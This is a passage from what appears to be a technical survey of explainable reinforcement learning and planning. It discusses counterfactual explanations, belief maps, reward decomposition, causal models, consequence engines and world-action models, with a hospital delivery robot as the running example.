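Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, object that these methods use an idea of a counterfactual taken from programs that make one-off decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan can try to earn more. But an agent that acts over many steps is always in a situation its earlier actions helped produce, and it may have no way to reach another situation that looks similar to it.

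Their example is a chess position. Someone asks in what position a particular move would be best, and a standard search returns a board that looks almost the same as the current one. No sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other, so the player cannot use the answer. They propose that distance should also count the steps needed to get from one situation to another, but they concede that calculating this exactly would take too much computation in large environments.

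How much it matters whether a position is reachable depends on why someone is asking. A player looking for a better position needs one they can reach. An engineer who wants to know what the policy responds to can learn something even from an unreachable position, just as imperfect pictures helped people looking for the flawed Space Invaders agent. But a learned policy may behave oddly in situations unlike those in its training, so a change of action that occurs only in such situations may reveal little about its usual behaviour.

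Gajcin and Dusparic also argue that explaining an action often requires looking at something other than the features of the current situation. Suppose a self-driving taxi takes a longer route than its passenger expects because it is going to pick up somebody else. The passenger needs to hear that the taxi would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver them first. A car's behaviour may likewise depend on how it weighs speed against safety. Passengers are also much more likely to ask about a route, which is made up of many actions, than about one small turn of the steering wheel.

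If a policy takes its goal as an input, an engineer can handle the taxi case by changing the goal and running the policy again. But if training has built the preference for speed into the policy itself, the engineer would have to train another policy to find out what a more cautious car would have done.

### Changing earlier actions

Gajcin and Dusparic's later *ACTER* (2024) searches for changes in what the agent did rather than in what it observed. It starts from the example of a car that crashes into the vehicle ahead. The car would not have crashed if it had been in the lane to its left or right. But another vehicle was blocking the way into the left lane, so only the right lane was a real option, and the moment of the crash alone does not show this.

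ACTER takes the last few actions before a failure and searches for a similar sequence that avoids it. The new sequence has to work in the original episode, with the other cars and all other chance events unchanged. Among the sequences that do, ACTER favors those that change few actions, change them only slightly and keep the earlier ones the same. It also favors sequences that would still work if chance events had gone differently. These aims conflict, so ACTER uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, and returns several sequences with different strengths. For example, one might have the car slow down and another might have it change lanes.

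An agent trained to drive on a simulated motorway crashed in 247 of 1,000 episodes. By changing some of the last five actions, ACTER found a way to avoid the crash in 89% of those episodes. The best of the simpler methods, which pick out one important action and try random replacements, did so in 53%. In a farming simulation, ACTER found a way to save the tomato plant in all 62 episodes in which the plant had died.

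The driving sequences also avoided the crash in about 85% of simulated variations. For the farm, every method scored 0.0 on this measure in the paper's results, which would mean the sequences saved the plant in the original weather but could not be relied on in any other.

People liked these explanations but did not learn more from them. In a study with 60 participants, half saw ACTER's alternative sequences and half saw only which action had been at fault. When shown new crashes, both groups identified the action to change about 42% of the time. They chose the right replacement in 17% of cases with ACTER and 18.5% without it. The ACTER group was significantly more confident that it understood the agent, which Gajcin and Dusparic call worrying.

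Unlike the other methods, ACTER examines what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. After a crash, it replays the altered actions in the simulator to test whether the car still crashes, without running the policy again. This requires an environment that can repeat the episode with the same chance events. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest building an approximate one from recorded data, but leave that to future work.

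The hospital has no such simulator, so the engineer can rerun the policy but not this morning's trip. Suppose one engineer set the wetness threshold at 0.4 after measuring how often the robot slipped at each reading, and another copied 0.4 from the manual for a robot with different wheels. Both robots would switch routes at the same reading, so the nurse would get the same correct answer about either one, whether or not it would have slipped at 0.55.

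## What action values leave out, and what can be added

An engineer can use the hospital robot's action values, −9 for the ramp and −8 for the corridor, to tell the nurse that the ramp scored one point worse, but not what would have gone wrong there. The −9 could come from a slippery ramp, where one trip in ten takes an hour longer than the rest, or from a steep ramp that the robot always climbs in 9 minutes. If the ward needs a medicine within ten minutes, the robot always arrives in time on the steep ramp but is late one time in ten on the slippery one.

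### How the detail gets lost

Q-learning, a common way to learn action values, adjusts one value after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward that followed and s′ the next situation. The "max" term is the value of the best action available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far the old value moves towards the new estimate.

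Suppose a trip up the slippery ramp counts as a single action that ends the delivery, so there is no later value to add. The ramp's value is currently −9 and α is 0.1. A smooth trip moves the value to −9 + 0.1 × (−3 + 9) = −8.4, while a slip moves it to −9 + 0.1 × (−63 + 9) = −14.4. If α shrinks slowly enough over many trips, the value settles at −9. Every trip affects the value, but the robot keeps no record of individual trips.

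Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that in general nobody can work backwards from learned values to the outcome an agent was aiming for. Their theorem covers any decision problem with more than one optimal policy, and they prove it with a small example. An agent starts in situation s₀ and can go up to s₁ or down to s₂, with no reward for either move. It then moves once more. From s₁, going up earns 2 and going down earns 1. From s₂, going down earns 2 and going up earns 1. Without discounting, the correct values are:

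| Situation | Value of going up | Value of going down |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 2 |
| s₁ | 2 | 1 |
| s₂ | 1 | 2 |

The agent can earn 2 by going up twice or down twice. The starting situation is worth 2 either way, so its value does not reveal which route the agent will follow. Yau and colleagues call this value ambiguity. They conclude that it would be no use training a program to predict an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar values.

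### How far the proof reaches

The example depends on a tie. If going down twice earned only 1.9, the values at s₀ would show that the agent goes up. Even with the tie, a person who has the whole table can work out what follows from going up if they also know where each move leads, which the table does not record. Going up takes the agent to s₁, where going up again has the higher value.

However, the ambiguity can arise without a tie. The corridor is the only best choice whether the ramp is slippery or steep, and the robot's action values are the same in both hospitals, so someone who has only those values cannot tell which kind of ramp it is. The conclusion therefore applies to more cases than the proof covers.

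An engineer with a simulator can supplement the action values by putting a simulated robot at the foot of the ramp a thousand times and counting the slips. Yau and colleagues object that this shows how the agent would fare now, which may differ from what it learned in training if the surroundings have changed or the learning method is biased. The simulation is better for a nurse who only wants to know what happens on the ramp, but the objection matters if she wants to know why the robot scored the ramp as it did.

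Another way around the proof is to watch the agent. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that an outsider can build without access to the agent's values, rewards or program, by counting how often the agent takes each action in each situation and what happens next. But if a robot always avoids the ramp, the outsider can't observe what would happen on it. The proof also leaves open what someone could learn from a policy that accepts many different goals.

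Knowing how the rewards work can help too. Suppose an agent's only reward is R, for finishing its task. If it is n steps from finishing, its action value is about Rγⁿ, so the value gives away the distance. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, convert it into an estimated probability of success:

P ≈ (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1)

Here σ is the chance that an action leads somewhere unintended, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. With this formula, a simulated robot arm that sorts objects could explain that it had not moved left because grabbing an object gave it a 59% chance of sorting everything, while moving left gave it only a 38% chance.

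People will find that easier to follow than a Q-value, but the percentages partly reflect distance to the goal. If γ is 0.9 and the goal is three steps away, Q/R is 0.729 and the formula gives 93%, even for an agent that never fails. Cruz and colleagues chose the curve to resemble success rates they had obtained by counting, and it matched them closely in a six-room navigation task. The formula cannot take negative values like the hospital robot's. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, add a step that rescales such values first, but rescaling cannot give different percentages to two ramps that both score −9.

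Cruz and colleagues also tried learning the probability of success directly, in a second table beside the Q-values. This table is updated in the same way, but without discounting and with a 1 for success in place of the reward. If the hospital defined success as arriving within ten minutes, the table would give 0.9 for the slippery ramp and 1 for the steep one. The robot only had to store information that was already available during training.

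### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues propose storing much more. For every situation and action, their agent learns a belief map, which is a list of how many times it can expect to visit each later situation and take each action there. With discounting, later visits count for less. The agent learns the maps alongside its values:

1. All values and all maps start at zero.
2. After each action, the agent updates the Q-value as usual.
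3. It then updates the map H for the same situation and action:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

The term 1(s, a) records one visit to the current situation and action. The action a\* has the highest Q-value in s′, so the map follows the same route that the Q-value is based on.

If the reward depends only on the situation and the action, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives back the Q-value:

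Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, u] × R(x, u)

The sum runs over every situation x and action u. Yau and colleagues prove that this equation holds throughout training. It holds at the start because both sides are zero. Every update then mixes old and new estimates in the same proportions on both sides, so they stay equal.

In the small example, the map for going up from s₀ contains a visit to s₁, and the map for going down contains a visit to s₂, though both give a value of 2. For the hospital robot, suppose that climbing the slippery ramp loses 3 points and recovering from a slip loses 60. The map would show one climb and 0.1 slips, which gives 1 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−60) = −9. The steep ramp's map would show no slips and one climb that loses 9 points, so its total would also be −9.

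The maps still contain only averages. An entry of 0.1 slips could mean one slip in every ten trips, or ten slips in one trip out of a hundred. The maps also don't show when anything happens, but later methods do. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) has the agent predict each of its next N rewards separately, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) does the same for other outcomes, including those of actions the agent would reject. Such a forecast could show that the robot would usually reach the ward by minute 3 if it took the slippery ramp.

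Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on a simplified game of blackjack, in which a player either draws cards ("hits") to get close to 21 without going over, or stops ("sticks"). When the trained agent has a hand worth 10 against a dealer's 7, its map for hitting shows that it expects to keep drawing until its total is high, with a peak at 20 because so many cards are worth 10.

A second agent, trained on a small, fixed set of past games, stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated how often another card would take it over 21. Its belief map revealed this mistake, but a simulator that dealt cards at the true odds would not have.

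Subtracting one map from another gives a contrast between two actions. In a game where a taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger, this sometimes revealed two equally good routes. In another case, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

The proof covers only agents that keep their values and maps in tables. A deep network starts with random weights, so the two sides of the equation are not equal at the start. If one network learns the values and another the maps, their errors need not match either. Yau and colleagues found that the taxi maps from deep networks were fuzzier but showed similar intentions. They also warn that such a map could misrepresent an agent's intention, which might matter when assigning blame for an accident.

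The size of the maps is also a problem. The taxi game has 500 situations and six actions, which makes 3,000 Q-values. A complete set of maps needs 3,000 numbers for each Q-value, or nine million in all. Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to a few human concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess.

### Splitting the reward

A designer can also keep different kinds of reward apart from the beginning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train an agent to learn a separate action value for each type of reward. The agent adds up these components and takes the action with the highest total. For the hospital robot, the components might be travel time and slip delays:

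| | Travel time | Slip delays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Slippery ramp | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| Corridor minus ramp | −5 | +6 | +1 |

The bottom row gives the nurse an answer in terms she can use. The corridor adds five minutes of travel but avoids an average of six minutes of slip delays. When there are many types of reward, Juozapaitis and colleagues show only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here that set contains only the slip delays.

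The components must all be estimated for the same future behavior. An earlier method trained each one as if the agent would later choose whatever was best for that type of reward alone. In a small grid world, this produced an agent that stood next to a treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. It did not take the treasure because that would have ended the game, and the value of the gold component still included gold to be collected elsewhere first. Juozapaitis and colleagues train every component on the action with the highest total value, and prove that the components then converge to their correct values when they are stored in a table.

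Looking at the components also showed that, close to the ground in a simulated moon landing, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which are small extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning. Avoiding a crash should have mattered most at that point. The problem would not have been visible from the total value alone.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such components help people without AI training. Its 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it decided 14 times which object to attack. One group saw only the game. The second also saw bars showing the value of each type of reward, the third also saw maps of which parts of the scene affected the agent's values, and the fourth also saw both the bars and the maps.

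Afterwards, participants described how the agent made decisions, and researchers scored the descriptions. The group that saw everything scored significantly higher than the group that saw only the game. People who saw reward bars, with or without the maps, scored higher than people who did not (p = 0.012). The evidence that the maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also helped some participants find a fault in the agent's values. These included large penalties for harming friendly units, even for many actions that attacked enemies. The agent had learned its values while making random exploratory moves, so they still factored in blunders that it no longer made. Only eight participants noticed this, and all had seen the bars.

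How much the components explain depends partly on how the agent chooses actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, extends the idea to actor-critic methods, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates values to train the actor. The components then show what training has been encouraging, but the actor does not add them up when it picks an action.

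### A causal graph beside the agent

Reward components show how much slipping counts against an action, but not what causes a slip. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) add a causal model, called an action influence model, that connects actions to their effects. They demonstrate it on an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables.

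A person first draws a graph of what affects what. For example, if the agent trains units, the number of supply depots and barracks affects how many fighting units it has, and if it attacks, the number of units affects how many enemy buildings it destroys. The program then uses the agent's experience during training to fit an equation to each effect, which estimates the effect's size.

Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The program traces the chain of effects from each action to the goal and reports where the chains differ. The agent has one supply depot, while the model's best conditions for building barracks include three. The program therefore answers that a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots in order to destroy enemy units and buildings. Despite the causal chain, this is close to an input counterfactual. Having three depots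 is among the conditions under which barracks would have been the right choice, and the answer does not forecast what would have happened if the agent had built them now.

To check the models, Madumal and colleagues used them to predict the agent's next action in six environments. The accuracy of the best version for each environment ranged from 57%, for a simulated walking robot, to 95%, for StarCraft II. Good predictions make a model more credible, but the agent learned without the graph, so it may have chosen the same actions in some other way.

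The researchers also tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. After watching clips of the game, each person predicted the agent's next action eight times. They scored 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal model | 10.90 |
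| More detailed causal model | 10.20 |

People given the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of variables (p = 0.034). Those given the detailed version did not. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from the clips. None of the explanations significantly affected trust.

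The main weakness is that someone has to draw the graph by hand. If the hospital's engineer leaves out slipping, the program will fit the remaining equations as well as it can, but its explanations will never include a slip.

### A world model beside the policy

*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) does not use the hand-drawn graph. Its agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. The agent learns action values in the usual way, while a second network learns a world model.

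To explain itself, the agent first looks for steps that are hard to avoid. From each point on its best route, it simulates a few random moves and then follows its policy again. If it keeps coming back through the same point, that point is important. This method identified getting the key, passing through the door and reaching the goal.

The user then gives the sequence of actions they expected. The agent simulates that sequence in the world model and reports the first important step the sequence would miss. For example, if the user is wrong about where the door is, the explanation shows the agent going through the door in the right place.

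In a study with 60 people, participants rated these important steps as a better explanation than randomly chosen steps from the route, and as more concise than the whole route. When the question was only why the agent took its next action, participants rated their understanding above 4 out of 5 on average. But earlier studies in this field found that people can feel they understand an agent without getting any better at predicting what it does.

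The method would not help the nurse much, because it explains why an expected sequence of actions fails to reach the goal, and the ramp does reach the ward. The robot avoids the ramp because that route takes longer on average. An engineer could still use the world model to simulate many trips up the ramp and report the range of delays. Those forecasts would be only as accurate as the model, which might be poor if the robot rarely tried the ramp in training. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate world model would spoil the explanations even if the policy was well trained.

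### Showing the other outcome

People may find it easier to watch an alternative than to read about it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) uses videos of a simulated car on a motorway to show both what the car did and what it could have done. At a chosen moment, the program forces the car to take its second-best action, then lets the policy drive for another seven steps. It then returns the simulator to the original moment and lets the car take its best action. In the video, a red car splits off from the original and follows the alternative course.

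The researchers trained three cars with different preferences for changing lanes, going fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which of two behaviours each car prioritised. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw all three types that explained individual choices.

| What people saw | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
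|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips of the car | 31% | – |
| Videos of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward components | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and components | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part alone in both studies. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but the first study did not have this problem. The videos show what happens, and the components show how much value the car assigns to it. People did not enjoy getting both, however. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the videos first.

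Changing a single action often makes little difference, because the policy can undo the change. If the program forces a car into the left lane, the car may move back. Amitai and colleagues therefore chose moments when the courses with and without the change ended in situations of very different value. They suggest that future versions could force a whole sequence of actions.

A single simulated trip can also mislead when the outcome depends on chance. If the nurse watched one trip up the slippery ramp, nine times out of ten she would see the robot arrive in 3 minutes and wonder why it ever takes the corridor. She would need to see many trips, or a summary of them.

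Contrasts are not always the best way to explain an agent. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differed from a familiar one. The complete descriptions generally worked better when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. The study concerned whole policies, so it does not show that someone who asks about the ramp would prefer a complete description.

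### Whether the prediction was the reason

An engineer can test whether an added prediction affects the robot's choice by deleting the prediction. The robot would still take the corridor without its table of success probabilities, its causal graph or its separate world model. Even an accurate forecast of the ramp's delays would therefore not be the reason for its choice, as with the robot that copied the porters.

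When an agent chooses by the total of its reward components, changing one component can change the choice. If the engineer sets the slip component to zero, the ramp scores −3 against the corridor's −8, and the robot takes the ramp. The predicted penalty for slipping was therefore part of what caused the robot to choose the corridor.

Belief maps describe how an agent's action values came about, but the agent doesn't use them to choose actions, so deleting them would not change its behavior. They are learned from the same experience as the action values and, when both are stored in tables, add up exactly to those values.

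Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, identify the general problem: a difference between two predicted futures cannot soundly explain an agent's preference if the agent may not have considered it. Their solution is to make the agent calculate its action values from the predictions:

Q(s, a) = C(f₁(s, a), …, fₙ(s, a))

Each f predicts the future total of something people can understand, such as minutes of travel or number of slips, and C is a learned function that combines the predictions into one value. For the hospital robot, C might subtract one point per minute of travel and 60 per slip. The predictions are 8 minutes and no slips for the corridor, and 3 minutes and 0.1 slips for the slippery ramp. Compared with the ramp, the corridor loses 5 points on travel and gains 6 on slips, which accounts for all of its 1-point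 advantage.

When C is more complicated than a weighted sum, the program moves gradually from one action's predictions to the other's and tracks how much each prediction changes the value along the way. These contributions still add up to the difference between the two actions' values.

Agents with the extra structure performed as well as ordinary ones in two standard control tasks. In a strategy game, the version with 17 predictions beat the opponent it had trained against in almost every match. But the designer has to decide in advance what the agent should predict.

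Lin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, but their examples include faithful explanations of bad decisions. One agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart without running off the track. Near the right-hand end, it sensibly pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror image of that situation, near the left-hand end, it pushed left again, and the explanation showed that it was giving too much weight to the pole's angle. In the strategy game, an agent left one of its bases almost undefended because it overvalued the damage it could do elsewhere.

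An agent of this kind predicts what each action will lead to and compares the predictions, so it just about meets the definition of a planner. But it makes each prediction in a single step, without working through the trip up the ramp moment by moment.

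## Choosing by comparing predicted consequences

A planner with a world model can work through both of the hospital robot's routes before the robot moves:

1. It lists the candidate actions, which are the ramp and the corridor.
2. It predicts the outcomes of each. The ramp takes 3 minutes with probability 0.9 and 63 minutes with probability 0.1, and the corridor always takes 8 minutes.
3. It gives each forecast a score. If the score is the average time, the ramp gets 9 minutes and the corridor gets 8.
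4. It chooses the action with the best score, which is the corridor.

The nurse can see from the same calculation why the robot did not take the ramp, so explaining the choice does not require a second model.

The calculation also shows what would have changed the choice. If p is the chance of slipping, the ramp averages 3 + 60p minutes, so it beats the corridor when

3 + 60p < 8, or p < 5/60 = 1/12

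The robot would have taken the ramp if its predicted chance of slipping had been below one in twelve, or about 8.3%. With that chance at 10%, it would have taken the ramp if a slip would have delayed it by less than 50 minutes, or if the corridor took more than 9 minutes.

The scoring rule is also part of the reason for the robot's choice. If the ward needs a medicine within five minutes and the planner scores each route by its chance of arriving in time, the ramp now scores 0.9 and the corridor 0. The robot then takes the ramp, even though the forecasts haven't changed.

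These forecasts describe trips in general. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) points out that, before the robot acts, a world model can only average over conditions it cannot observe. The nurse therefore cannot tell from the 9-minute forecast how a trip by the ramp would have gone this morning.

### Robots with a consequence engine

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his colleagues built small wheeled robots that choose in this way. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) call the central component a consequence engine. This simulator models the robot, its surroundings and anyone moving nearby. It simulates the robot's possible next actions and sends recommendations to the ordinary controller, which can also run without it.

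They introduce the idea with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. The engine rates the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

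If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes the action that is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person, so here it turns right and causes a collision. The last row shows why it did not stand still. A reactive robot with a rule to intercept anyone near a hole might move the same way, but it would have no predicted outcome for standing still.

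In the experiments, the hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square, and a second robot, which could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, stood in for the person. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real time, so every half second it could test about 30 candidate actions for 10 simulated seconds each. The candidates were movements to points on a six-by-five grid. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions in place of the robot's own sensors.

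On its own, the robot always got round the hole. When one other robot headed for the hole, it left its route and diverted that robot every time. Winfield and his colleagues then sent two robots towards the hole at once. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

Although the robot had enough time to save one of the other two, Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, reports that it sometimes "dithers". It started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other and changed direction. In a later version with humanoid robots, it switched in three of five trials. The successes came partly from luck, because small differences in starting positions and times sometimes meant that the engine detected one robot's danger first.

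The robot could explain each turn it made while dithering, because every half-second choice has its own table of predicted outcomes. But it never compared sticking with one rescue against switching back and forth, so the tables don't show why it saved nobody.

Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, also describes a comparison between the consequence engine and a purely reactive approach. A robot had to get down a corridor in which five others were moving at random. With the consequence engine, it travelled slightly further, but the likelihood of another robot coming too close fell to zero. Winfield suggests that such a robot could keep its discarded simulations and put them into words, for example that it would have hit a wall if it had turned left. The storytelling robot is only a thought experiment in that paper, but the engine already runs the simulations it would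 need.

### Imposing the other plan

People also ask about options that a planner never scored, or that it scored but kept no record of. A common solution in explainable planning is to solve the problem again with the person's alternative as a requirement. For the nurse's question, the program adds the requirement "go by the ramp", the planner finds the best plan that satisfies it, and the program compares that plan with the original.

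This is harder for a robot arm, because its path is a continuous series of joint positions and few people can specify one that works. Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, built a program that repairs the person's suggestion before judging it:

1. The person sets a few positions along the path they expected, and the program joins them up.
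2. The program checks the path against the robot's constraints, such as avoiding collisions. If the path breaks one, the program looks for a similar path that does not, and asks whether the person meant that.
3. It compares the cost of this path with the cost of the robot's own.
4. If the robot's path is cheaper, the program gives that as the explanation. If it is not, the program reports that the planner would have needed a starting guess closer to the person's path.

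In one test, a simulated robot reached for a handle, and an imagined user asked why it had not approached from the front. The suggested path made the robot hit an object behind it. The program found a similar path that avoided the collision and replied that the robot's own path required less joint movement. A useful answer would also need to identify which movements made the difference.

Another test used a planner that keeps improving its path until it runs out of time. After 10 seconds, the planner had found a path to a shelf, and the user asked why the robot did not go round the left side of the table. The program ran the planner for longer, and after about 30 seconds the planner found a path like the one the user had suggested. Neither the table nor the robot's arm had ruled out the left side, so the program answered that the planner had had too little time.

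This result complicates the use of replanning as an explanation. If a planner always finds the fastest route, the ramp's longer travel time explains why the robot avoided it, since the robot would have taken the ramp if it had been faster. If the planner can stop early, it may never have evaluated the ramp. Replanning would then accurately predict that the ramp takes 9 minutes, but that prediction would have played no part in the choice.

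Twenty-nine roboticists with motion planning experience rated the program's explanations. Their median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for every type of explanation, compared with 4 for the way their usual planners explain failures. Brandão and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the planner better. Three of the roboticists wanted the program to say why the path on the left took longer to find.

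Sometimes the alternative a person has in mind is leaving out a step. Lindner and Olz (2022), in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, give the example of a robot that has to serve a coke and keep one in the fridge, which only has room for one. The robot serves the coke and then refills the fridge. Many programs explain a plan by tracing which steps make later ones possible. Since the robot can only refill an empty fridge, such a program might report that the robot served the coke to refill the fridge.

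Lindner and Olz instead change one fact and check whether a shorter plan would then reach the goal. If the fridge had still contained a coke after the robot served one, the robot could have stopped there. The empty fridge therefore made refilling necessary, which better explains why the robot did not just serve the drink and leave.

### Routes through unseen rooms

A robot in an unfamiliar building has to compare routes that it has mostly not seen. Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, uses a planner whose candidates are the boundaries between seen and unseen space, such as an open doorway. From a panoramic image, a neural network estimates three numbers for each boundary: the chance P that the goal can be reached that way, the remaining distance S if it can, and the distance E that the robot will waste if it cannot. The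 expected distance is

Q = D + P × S + (1 − P) × (E + N)

Here D is the distance to the boundary, and N is the expected distance of the best remaining option after a dead end.

Suppose a doorway 2 metres away has a 30% chance of leading to the goal. If it does, the goal is another 10 metres on. If it is a dead end, the robot wastes 20 metres. A hallway is certain to reach the goal in 40 metres, whether or not the robot tries the doorway first. Trying the doorway first would take an average of 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (20 + 40) = 47 metres, so the robot takes the hallway. It would have tried the doorway if the chance of it leading to the goal had been above 44%.

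With many boundaries, there are too many numbers to vary by hand. Stein's program adjusts the neural network in small steps until the planner chooses the action the person asked about. It then reports the changes in the estimates, usually only the four that matter most. Because all the estimates come from one network, the others shift a little too, so the four reported changes might not be quite enough on their own to change the planner's choice.

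Stein tested whether these explanations could correct the robot. He took the 50 simulated trips through university buildings on which the robot had done worst compared with a simple planner that treats all unseen space as empty. At the start of the longest stretch of bad choices, an oracle that knew the whole map supplied a better action. The program worked out how the network's estimates would have to change to lead to that action, and the robot used the changed network for the rest of the trip.

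| | Average distance | Successful corrections |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 124.2 | – |
| Changing four estimates | 93.8 | 37 of 50 |
| Changing all estimates | 92.8 | 43 of 50 |
| Simple planner | 85.1 | – |

The corrections removed most of the excess distance, which is good evidence that the explanations identify estimates that affect the robot's behaviour. Stein also used the procedure to train the network from the start. Over 1,000 trips through new buildings, the robot then averaged 42.5, compared with 44.3 without this part of the training and 46.7 for the simple planner.

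However, this training rewards estimates that produce good routes, even if the estimates are inaccurate. The network may learn to exaggerate a doorway's chances if that stops the robot from missing shortcuts. An explanation that gives a 60% chance would then be faithful, because the planner used that number, but it would mislead anyone who took 60% as the real odds. The explanation also doesn't show what in the image led to the estimate. Stein did not test the explanations on people.

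### Running a world model backwards

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, show people a picture of the situation that would have favoured the other action. Their agent is based on DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model and trains a policy inside it. The trained policy acts without comparing candidate actions, so the agent is not a planner by the definition used here, although a planner could use its world model.

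Singh and colleagues add a reverse world model, which predicts the situation before an action from the action and the situation after it. They train it on the same experience as the ordinary world model, with the order of events reversed.

If the nurse had expected the ramp, the ordinary model would show the robot partway up it. The reverse model would then produce a picture of the junction as it should have looked beforehand, perhaps with a dry ramp or an empty tray. She could compare this picture with the real junction and dry the ramp.

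In the experiment, 70 people watched an agent try to make coffee in a simple game with odd recipes, which could include ingredients such as lava. The agent had been trained only in a fixed layout. The researchers then removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agent failed or worked inefficiently. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a one in sixteen chance of being right. All participants saw a video and four snapshots, and one group also saw the image the reverse model had produced for each snapshot.

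| Change | Correct with the drawings | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All | 65% | 27% |

This is a large effect, and the group with the drawings took no longer and reported less mental effort. But the researchers trained the agents to be brittle. An agent that has seen only one layout will predict that layout, so the drawings may have come close to showing the answer. A robot that has worked in many hospitals would make less definite predictions.

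Singh and colleagues also do not report checking whether the policy would choose the other action in the drawn situation. The reverse model learns from the agent's own experience which situations came before an action, so the agent did take that action in similar situations, but this is weaker evidence than running the policy on the picture. The researchers suggest that people could control a robot by using the drawings to rearrange a room, but the study did not test this.

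### World-action models

Some recent robots predict a future every time they act but do not compare actions. A world-action model first predicts what will happen next, often as a series of images, then infers which action goes with that future. Unlike the hospital planner's forecast, the prediction in the first step does not start from a chosen action. The second step needs an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action behind an observed change (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*).

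Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, compares three ways of choosing:

| Method | What it predicts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | An action, from the situation | Acts as the demonstrators did |
| World-action model trained on demonstrations | A future, from the situation, and then an action, from the future | Acts as the demonstrators did |
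| Comparison with a world model | A future for each candidate action | Takes the action with the best predicted outcome |

Yu proves that the first two methods produce the same behaviour under ideal conditions. Suppose the porters take the corridor on 80% of trips and the ramp on 20%, and slip on one ramp trip in ten. A world-action model learns to predict a corridor trip with probability 0.8, a smooth ramp trip with probability 0.18 and a slip on the ramp with probability 0.02. It then picks the route that fits the predicted future, so it takes the corridor 80% of the time and the ramp 0.18 + 0.02 = 20% of the time, as would a robot that copied the porters directly.

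The general result follows from the rules of probability. If h is what the robot has observed, y a future and a an action, then

Σ p(y | h) × p(a | h, y) = p(a | h)

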